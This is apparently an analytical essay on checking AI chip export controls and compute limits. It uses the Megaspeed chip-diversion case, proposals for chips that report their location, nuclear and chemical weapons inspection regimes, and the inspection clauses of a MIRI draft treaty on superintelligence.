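A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. US officials worried that the company might ship it elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that other chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive proof. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* relays this account in Arabic from the New York Times, which attributed it to unnamed people. Unopened boxes are weak evidence, because a company could have them whether it was fitting out a new hall or about to resell its servers. A second visit some weeks later would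 have helped distinguish between these cases.

The next check the government has described came nine months later. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. This chronology comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which does not identify the chips involved or give the result of the check.

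Megaspeed has not disclosed how many chips it owns, which models they are or what BIS examined, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* points out. In November 2026 the company said it had hired an American law firm to make an inventory.

Inspectors with Nvidia's sales records could have tested for missing chips by checking a fairly small random sample. If a buyer had resold 5% of its chips, inspectors who asked to see 60 chips picked at random from those records would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the sampling formula given earlier. The list has to come from the seller because a dishonest buyer would leave the missing chips off its own. Inspectors also have to open any sealed boxes and read the numbers on the chips, since a box may be empty.

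Nvidia said its staff had also visited Megaspeed's facilities several times and had found no evidence of diversion on a visit in October 2025. But Nvidia had earned money from the customer it was checking. Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centres where Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, rents space. When people took these visits as a sign of innocence, the ministry replied that they were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

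Ending direct sales may not have cut off the supply. Trade records cited in The Business Times' *马来西亚否认已为Megaspeed开脱，正在调查芯片非法再出口问题* show that a shipment of Nvidia circuit boards reached Speedmatrix in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban. The records do not show who sold the boards or that anyone broke the law.

The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that this happened after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce investigators. They also cite a Commerce spokesman's reply that the department had followed proper procedure. Outsiders can hardly judge between the two accounts, because no independent body had approved the checks or received their results.

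On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but the rule contains no finding that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List Over Risk* (2026). The listing came 17 months after the June 2025 check and, by Megaspeed's account, did not follow a refusal, as the company says it cooperated with American inspections. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue every legal remedy, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

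By the end of November the United States had announced no charges against Megaspeed. Malaysia was still working with its customs service to find out whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, and its prime minister said he had seen no indication that any had. Singaporean police were investigating whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. Singapore said it had received limited information or help from the United States in its 2025 investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

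Bloomberg reporters found restricted chips in China without an inspection. A Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan, and the lender's filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Taiwan's Gigabyte. Gigabyte later traced the rack to an unnamed Malaysian customer and said it had shipped the rack legally in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in August 2025, has links to the Shanghai site, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

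### What a chip's location leaves out

If inspectors had found all of Megaspeed's chips in its racks in Malaysia, it would have passed a check on location, but a company in Shanghai could still have been using those chips over the internet to train a model. Renting out chips this way was not necessarily illegal. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

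The interim rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, whether a supplier needs a licence can depend on a data centre's planned computing capacity and on whether its customers are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The capacity threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

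An officer can count 760 chips but cannot tell from the racks who is renting them. Identifying the customers requires contracts and billing records, and confirming what they run would require the workload checks described earlier. The host government may not know who the customers are either. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, although The Straits Times reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. In late November, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Nvidia to identify its Malaysian buyers.

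Malaysia has told operators with advanced chips to follow the interim rule, which should make visits easier. But even if its government lets an American officer read serial numbers, it may well object if the officer asks for a Malaysian company's customer files. When BIS asks for permission, it would need to say whether it wants to see the serial numbers or the customer files.

### Chips that report where they are

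Congress may soon require exported AI chips to come with a way to check their location. The Chip Security Act would leave the method to the Commerce Department. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

The third option can rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip sends back an answer signed with a secret key. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200,000 km per second, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

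200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow answer is inconclusive, because a busy network can also cause one, and the method fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that signals would also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

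Visits would still be necessary even with signals. A chip in a box has no power and cannot respond, so a signal would not have settled the question about the boxes at Megaspeed. But signals could help BIS decide where to go, since officers could start with the sites whose chips had stopped responding. This would help considerably when one officer covers a whole region.

The bill might equally lead to more visits, because the version a House committee passed in March 2026 permits periodic on-site audits as one method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or short-notice, and that an operator who knows the date can move things beforehand. Commerce could still order surprise audits under that wording if the host government agreed.

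Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The March version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

On 30 November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where, so that Commerce can audit them. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

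None of these location checks would let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require operators to have licences to run advanced chips, and each chip to verify its licence before connecting.

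## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspections are approved and limited

A government that joins an arms control treaty gives most of its permission for inspections in advance, whereas BIS has to ask a foreign government's permission for each visit to a data centre. The treaty sets out who can order an inspection, what inspectors may do and what the inspected country can refuse.

### What nuclear inspectors may visit

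The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to bombs. Each country signs an agreement with the agency, usually based on a model text from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. The government reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the reports.

The IAEA model provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections. Ad hoc inspections mostly take place at the start, when inspectors check a country's first report. The inspectors may go anywhere that the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material is present. Meanwhile, the agency and the government agree on "strategic points" in each facility, where inspectors can measure or watch the material without seeing the rest of the plant. Routine inspections may then cover only those points and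 the accounting records. The strategic points of a data centre might be its electricity meter, its outside cables and the racks where inspectors read serial numbers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. Officials from the inspected country may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. A government can also ask inspectors to study sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. This rule would also suit inspections of an AI developer's training code.

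The model even caps the amount of inspecting. A reactor gets at most a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days, since the agency counts 300 days to the year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum number of inspector-days a year is

30 × √*E*,

where *E* is the number of kilograms the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. With 400 kg, the limit is 600 days. With 1,600 kg it is 1,200, so four times as much plutonium only doubles the limit. (Small plants have a minimum allowance of 450 days.) An AI agreement could tie inspection days to a site's chip count in the same way, and operators would know in advance the most they would have to put up with.

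A country can also reject individual inspectors. The agency's Director General proposes each inspector by name, and the government has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can withdraw its acceptance later, and the model agreement does not require it to give reasons. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. This veto helps keep out spies, but a government that is hiding violations could also use it to reject the inspectors most likely to find them.

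The agency can carry out a special inspection when it finds a country's information inadequate. These inspections can go beyond the strategic points, but the agency must first consult the government and get its agreement to the extra access. If the two sides disagree, the Board can consider the question, and either side can take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators. In an urgent case the Board can call on the country to give access without waiting for the tribunal.

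These rules work well for material that a country has declared. In the 1980s, however, Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons at Tuwaitha, in buildings that IAEA inspectors had no access to even though they visited the site regularly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that safeguards focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

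The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A country that accepts it has to report more about its nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places, including any building on a nuclear site. The agency normally gives 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, but two hours can be enough if inspectors are already on the site. When the agency has a question about a country's reports, it usually has to let the government explain before it asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Under the protocol, a proposed inspector now counts as accepted unless the government objects within three months.

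According to Baker, inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the Additional Protocol than under the older agreements, because doing so is politically much easier. The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask to see a building as part of its ordinary work, without announcing that it has lost confidence in the government. Baker also finds no known major failure of safeguards where the protocol applies. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few countries are known to have tried to cheat under the protocol, and any that succeeded would not appear in the record.

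### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. But the IAEA concluded from samples taken at the Yongbyon nuclear site that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had made.

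In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked for a special inspection of the two places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. On 25 February the Board looked at the satellite images and called on North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was the basis for its safeguards.

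The agreement gave the Board three options. It could call for urgent access, which it had already done. It could declare that the agency was unable to verify that no material had gone into weapons. It could also report North Korea to the United Nations Security Council, and possibly cut off the agency's technical help. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in breach and report it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

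North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and negotiated a deal with the United States the following year. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The refusal was some evidence that the government had something to hide, since an innocent government would have had good reason to open the two sites. But neither the Board nor the inspectors could open them by force. An international body can decide whether an inspection request is justified, but if the government refuses, access depends on what other governments will do about it.

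The agency has hardly used special inspections since. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria allowed one visit to the site and refused others. Heinonen (2010), who had just retired as head of the agency's safeguards department, argued in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the circumstances clearly warranted a special inspection and that the agency's reluctance was damaging its authority. In 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council without first trying a special inspection.

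### Chemical challenge inspections and the vote to stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further for suspicious sites by letting any member country demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member country, declared or not. The inspected country has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supplies the inspectors.

The accusing government sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. The request must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the country is suspected of breaking, and the information behind the suspicion. The accusing government can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, but does not decide whether the evidence is good enough.

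The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Under the treaty article reproduced in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may vote. If both have seats on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members abstain or are absent.

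*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the OPCW's Executive Council normally needs the votes of two thirds of its members, or 28, for important decisions. The negotiators, however, arranged for challenge inspections to go ahead unless the Council votes to stop them. A government that doesn't want to offend either side can abstain, which makes the inspection more likely to go ahead. Trapp, a chemist, advised during the negotiations and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

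The usual safeguard against weak requests applies after the inspection. The Council reviews the inspectors' report, considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the costs. A country that recklessly accuses its rivals therefore risks embarrassment and expense, but only after inspectors have visited the accused country's site.

### The timetable and the perimeter

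The procedure, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, is very exact about time. These are the deadlines for a site that the country has not declared:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the request | The Council's chance to stop the inspection ends |
| At least 12 hours before the team is due to enter the country | The Director-General tells the inspected country which site it is |
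| 12 hours after the team's arrival | The country starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The country accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The country has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 72 hours after the team reaches a disputed perimeter | The country's proposal becomes final if the two sides still disagree |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access inside the requested perimeter |
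| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the country agrees to extend it |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team delivers its final report |

The accusing country draws the perimeter around the site. It must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the inspected country objects, it can propose a different perimeter, but that perimeter must enclose the whole of the one requested. The inspected country can therefore make the inspectors start further away, but it can't leave out a suspicious building.

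While the two sides argue, the inspectors watch the exits from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the site. They may film and log traffic, take air and soil samples, and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave.

These rules would stop somebody from driving away a tank of nerve agent, but a data centre employee could carry a checkpoint out on a drive or send it to another country over the network. A government that used every deadline could also keep inspectors out for five days after learning which site they wanted to see. An AI version would have to secure the records and the network connections as soon as the country received notice, long before any dispute over the site's perimeter.

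### How managed access works

Managed access starts with a briefing at the site, where the inspected country can point out equipment, documents and areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan listing the places they want to see and what they want to do there, and negotiate it with the inspected country.

The country may protect secrets at each sensitive place by removing papers, covering equipment, turning off displays, or admitting only one or two inspectors. It can restrict chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains substances on the convention's lists. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a given number of rooms or buildings and see only those.

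The country must then find another way to answer the question. If it has covered a machine, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The convention requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. The inspectors record how much access they got, so their report will show if a country hid a lot.

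Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and use more intrusive ones only as necessary. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Suppose inspectors are looking for undeclared chips in a hall with 200 racks, and the operator lets them choose only 20 to open. If ten racks hold undeclared chips, the inspectors have a 66% chance of opening at least one of them. If they can open 40 racks, the chance rises to 90%. The two sides could negotiate how many racks to open, and the inspectors would not need to see how the operator has wired the hall.

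The convention also lets a country log off its computers before inspectors enter a room, though this measure would suit data centres poorly. It protects recipes in a chemical plant and leaves the tanks in place, but in a data centre it could end the computing job the inspectors came to check. An AI agreement would have to let the operator cover the screens but forbid it to stop the machines.

Britain tested these methods in trial inspections of its own government sites. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), John Walker of the British Foreign Office reports that inspectors could be given some form of access to every building, however sensitive. He also found that hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious, because the inspectors felt they were being led. These were friendly exercises, and a hostile government would not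 have tried as hard to find a compromise.

Chemical companies worry that sample analysis will reveal their products, so in routine industry inspections the OPCW uses software that can run in a "blinded" mode. Tucker writes in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that the software compares a sample with a database of about 2,000 listed chemicals and related substances and reports only the matches, so the inspector never sees what else the sample contains. This software has been in use for years and is close to the sealed computer that researchers propose for checking AI training. However, a cheat can evade it by making something that isn't on the list.

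### Why no country has asked for one

No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, "cannot initiate any investigation" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025), so a challenge inspection requires a government willing to make an accusation.

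Tucker lists several drawbacks to this: political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. In a hypothetical case from his 2002 workshop, the United States suspects a chemical plant partly because it has intercepted a phone call between two managers. The convention requires an accuser to provide all appropriate information behind its concern, but if the United States mentioned the call, the other government would learn that someone was listening.

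The accuser may also doubt that the inspectors will find anything, since they have three and a half days inside and the host has had time to remove evidence. If they find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect appears to have been cleared. John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, gave a different reason for holding back in February 2002. He told Arms Control Today that the OPCW was a very troubled organisation (*U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*). The United States was then in conflict with the OPCW's Director-General, whom the members removed that April.

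Governments have also found less confrontational ways to get inspectors in. Over the past decade, the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, in several cases after the host had asked for help.

Governments have sometimes used force instead of requesting an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection. It would have been a good test of the procedure, and the Council was very unlikely to find the 31 votes needed to stop it. But the three governments wanted to punish the attack and deter further ones, which inspectors could not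 do.

After so long without practice, even travel arrangements have gaps. Of the convention's 193 members, 51 had not told the OPCW which airport or border crossing its inspectors should use, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. A tenth had given no usable answer about visas, and the 12-hour deadline does little to speed up an inspection if the team then has to wait a week for a visa.

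The unused procedure may still have discouraged some cheating, because no government can be sure that its rivals will never invoke it, but nobody can measure this effect. The contrast with the Additional Protocol suggests that inspections happen more often when the inspectorate can order them itself without accusing a government of cheating.

### Limits by vote, area and number

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a country that suspects a secret nuclear test can request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote in favour within 96 hours of the request. If 25 members supported an inspection, ten opposed it and 16 abstained, the request would fail. If the council used the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead, because stopping it would take 39 votes.

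Diplomats call the chemical rule a "red light" system and the test ban rule a "green light" system. A green light system gives the inspected country more protection against harassment, and inspectors backed by 30 governments are harder to turn away. But a suspected country with powerful allies can block an inspection by persuading just 22 members not to vote for it. The green light system has not been used in a real case because the test ban treaty is not in force. Baker notes that 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several have not.

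The test ban treaty also limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. Inspectors need room to search because sensor stations around the world can detect the tremor from an explosion but cannot always locate it exactly. An area that size would do little to limit an AI inspection. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, covers only about 1,350 square kilometres. A limit on the number of halls, racks or chips inspected would protect operators better.

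New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. Ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. The inspecting side chose where to go and didn't have to accuse the other side or win a vote first. Because of the quota, it had to choose carefully, and the other side knew the most visits it would have to host.

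A quota on inspections works best when the items being counted stay in place. A missile kept in the same silo for ten years is very likely to be there when inspectors come. But a training run may last only three months. If inspectors could make 18 visits a year, spread evenly, to sites chosen at random from 60 large data centres, they would make four or five visits during the run, and the chance that they visited a particular site in that time would be about 7.5%. Visits under a quota would therefore need meters or logs that cover the months between visits to each site.

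An inspection quota also works only while both countries cooperate. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022.

| Inspection | Who can start it | Approval | Main limit on scope | How the inspected country can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, routine | The agency | None for each visit | Strategic points; maximum inspector-days | Reject named inspectors |
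| IAEA, special | The agency | The country's agreement, though the Board can call for urgent access | Places and information agreed in consultation | Go to the Board or to arbitration |
| Chemical, challenge | Any member country | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote against | The perimeter; 84 hours | Propose a wider perimeter; use managed access |
| Nuclear test ban | Any member country | 30 of 51 must vote in favour | 1,000 square kilometres | Argue its case to the Council; use managed access |
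| New START | Either country | None for each visit | 18 visits a year | Raise it in the treaty's joint commission |

### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988. For 13 years, up to 30 of them at a time watched the trucks leaving the gate to make sure none carried a banned missile. Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

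Two rivals usually inspect each other in this way. The database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties mentioned at the start is held by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. The 95% figure for countries inspecting each other under bilateral treaties counts mechanisms, and one treaty can contain several. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same data but counts 31 treaties instead of 33, gives the underlying numbers as 58 of 61 mechanisms. The figure reflects the practice of a few pairs of countries, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, more than dozens of separate decisions.

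Even under multilateral treaties, where the figure for institutional inspectors is 47.4%, countries inspecting one another remain slightly more common. But Chennery and colleagues find that institutions are the inspectors in nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, compared with only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, and the count covers what treaties provide for, including the chemical procedure that nobody has used. It therefore can't establish whether negotiators were right to trust institutions with investigating accusations.

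Andersson Sundén and colleagues also find that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. Bilateral treaties more often rely on satellites and other national intelligence. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in bilateral treaties. An AI treaty between many countries could include such clauses too, for example a promise not to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment from satellites.

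### Where AI differs

A chip's purpose is harder to establish than a missile's, but chemical inspectors face a similar problem, because most of what the OPCW inspects is ordinary industry. According to Tucker, by November 2006, 77 countries had declared 5,225 plants that made chemicals outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and 10–15% of them had equipment flexible enough that they might be able to make warfare agents or their ingredients. The convention deals with this by banning toxic chemicals unless a country intends them for a permitted purpose and has them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors can compare what a plant makes with what its customers buy.

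Inspectors could compare a cluster's workload with its declared purpose in much the same way, but one training run can serve several purposes at once. A developer that trains a model to write better software may also get one that is better at breaking into computers, whereas a pesticide factory does not produce nerve gas as a side effect. Even an honest declaration would not show whether the run was dangerous, so inspectors would also need to test the model.

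Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical traces, which AI inspectors may lack. Baker points out that weapons-grade material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and that uranium and plutonium are easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration from samples taken long after the event. A chip looks the same whether or not it ran a prohibited job last month, and if someone has wiped the logs, inspectors may have no evidence left to examine.

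Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first expanded its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, when they added the nerve agents known as novichoks. Soviet chemists had developed these in the 1970s and 1980s, but the members added them only after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury. AI training methods change faster, so a treaty with a fixed list of forbidden methods would be out of date within a year or two. Its members could let a technical committee update the rules, but governments dislike accepting inspections under rules they have not yet seen.

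Arms control inspections have also covered privately owned sites. The plant in Utah belonged to Hercules, a private company, and most chemical plants are private. But Hercules made missile parts for the American government, so its main customer wanted the inspections to succeed. An AI developer sells mostly to businesses and the public, and the secrets at risk are its own. Under the chemical weapons procedure, the government negotiates managed access with the inspectors, and the company has no formal role in the negotiation. The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, which is why the United States passed its own statute on warrants for these inspections. In a country without such a law, the government could give up a company's secrets to protect its own.

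Baker is still fairly optimistic. Almost all countries have told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Disclosing the address of a data centre seems minor by comparison. But his optimism depends on methods for checking chips without exposing what they run, and on an early, limited system that governments can strengthen later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and from medium-range missiles to long-range ones.

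Governments have tended to strengthen inspections only after a failure. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme in 1991, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997. A six-year delay was tolerable for reactors, which take nearly as long to build, but AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

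## Challenge inspections in a draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that includes rules for inspections. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead other countries in halting work towards superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Another version is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The two versions share much of their wording but differ on who approves an inspection.

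Neither proposal is close to becoming law. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes itself as an illustrative example and admits that its writers are not well versed in international law. But it is a full text, so readers can test its clauses. Few people have attempted anything as concrete, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) observed when it proposed an earlier moratorium.

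### What the treaty would prohibit and monitor

Under the draft treaty in MIRI's paper, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, or use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. People could keep using the models they already have.

A developer planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to report its code, its data and the compute it expected to use. Inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. But the treaty's technical body, which coordinates the monitoring, could ask for checkpoints and the finished model, so the ban on removing devices protects the weights less than it seems to.

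Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster is of little use for a prohibited run. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

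If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* makes inspection of declared facilities continuous, so nobody has to authorise each visit. A new International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the inspections. Its methods would include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeating declared jobs at its own facility to check that they match. The paper does not specify where that facility would be. It adds that chips might contain a mechanism for switching them off remotely if the two leading countries could not verify compliance.

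If the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. In most of the arrangements described so far, an inspection that reveals too little ends inconclusively. Here the operator loses the use of its chips, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. Officials could also close a data centre without finding any wrongdoing. In the paper's version, only the United States or China could veto that decision.

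### The terms of a challenge inspection

Article X covers sites that a country may not have declared, or where it may be breaking the rules. Any member country can request a challenge inspection. The treaty's own analysts can in effect do so too, because the Executive Council may act on their findings without a request. This improves on the chemical weapons procedure, which requires a government to make the accusation.

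Once the Council calls for an inspection, the country concerned must give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the treaty. Each country would host at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

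The two versions of the treaty differ as follows:

| | MIRI's paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Changes to the limit of 20 | Consensus | Majority |
| Inspectors | People on lists kept by the technical body | Officials of the new agency, from similar lists |
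| Further access to results | The technical body gives the United States and China everything it has | No such clause |

The paper suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter in a country, because smelters use as much electricity as large data centres and could conceal one. If those visits counted towards the limit of twenty inspections a year, inspecting all the smelters in a country with 60 of them would take three years and leave no inspections for anything else.

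The rule on inspectors also leaves unclear who approves them on the requesting side when the Council acts on its analysts' findings, since no country has requested the inspection. The inspected country could reject every inspector. A requirement to keep at least 50 approved inspectors on the list at all times would prevent this.

### From a whistleblower's report to entry

If a government hid 125 servers with eight H100s each in a warehouse, those 1,000 chips would pass the prohibited threshold in about 12 days, according to the paper's estimates.

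An electrician who wired the building reports the cluster through the treaty's confidential channel. The treaty would void any non-disclosure agreement that barred her from reporting it, forbid retaliation, and require member countries to offer her and her family protection. Her report matters because the cluster is hard to spot from outside. The chips draw only about 0.7 megawatts, and the paper rates satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s but only somewhat useful at 1,000. It rates whistleblowers as very useful for international verification of clusters of every size down to 16 H100s.

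The analysts check the register and find no cluster at that address. They also find a trader who bought 1,000 chips and cannot show where they went. They report both findings to the Council without naming the electrician.

The Council could now ask the government for an explanation, and the paper's dispute procedure would give the government five days to provide one. That is enough time to empty a warehouse, so the Council would do better to skip this step and vote at once, as Article X allows.

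If it approves the inspection, the 24 hours begin. A few lorries could carry 125 servers, so somebody has to be at the exits almost immediately. Neither version explains how foreign officials would get there before the host government had let them in, though inspectors already stationed at declared facilities nearby might be able to go. Neither requires the host to disconnect the site from the internet, so staff could still send the model's weights abroad while officials searched vehicles.

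Inspectors only have to count chips. An undeclared cluster above the limit is a violation regardless of what it has been used for, so they do not need to read logs or see the model. This is the best feature of the design, because finding chips is usually weak evidence of a violation.

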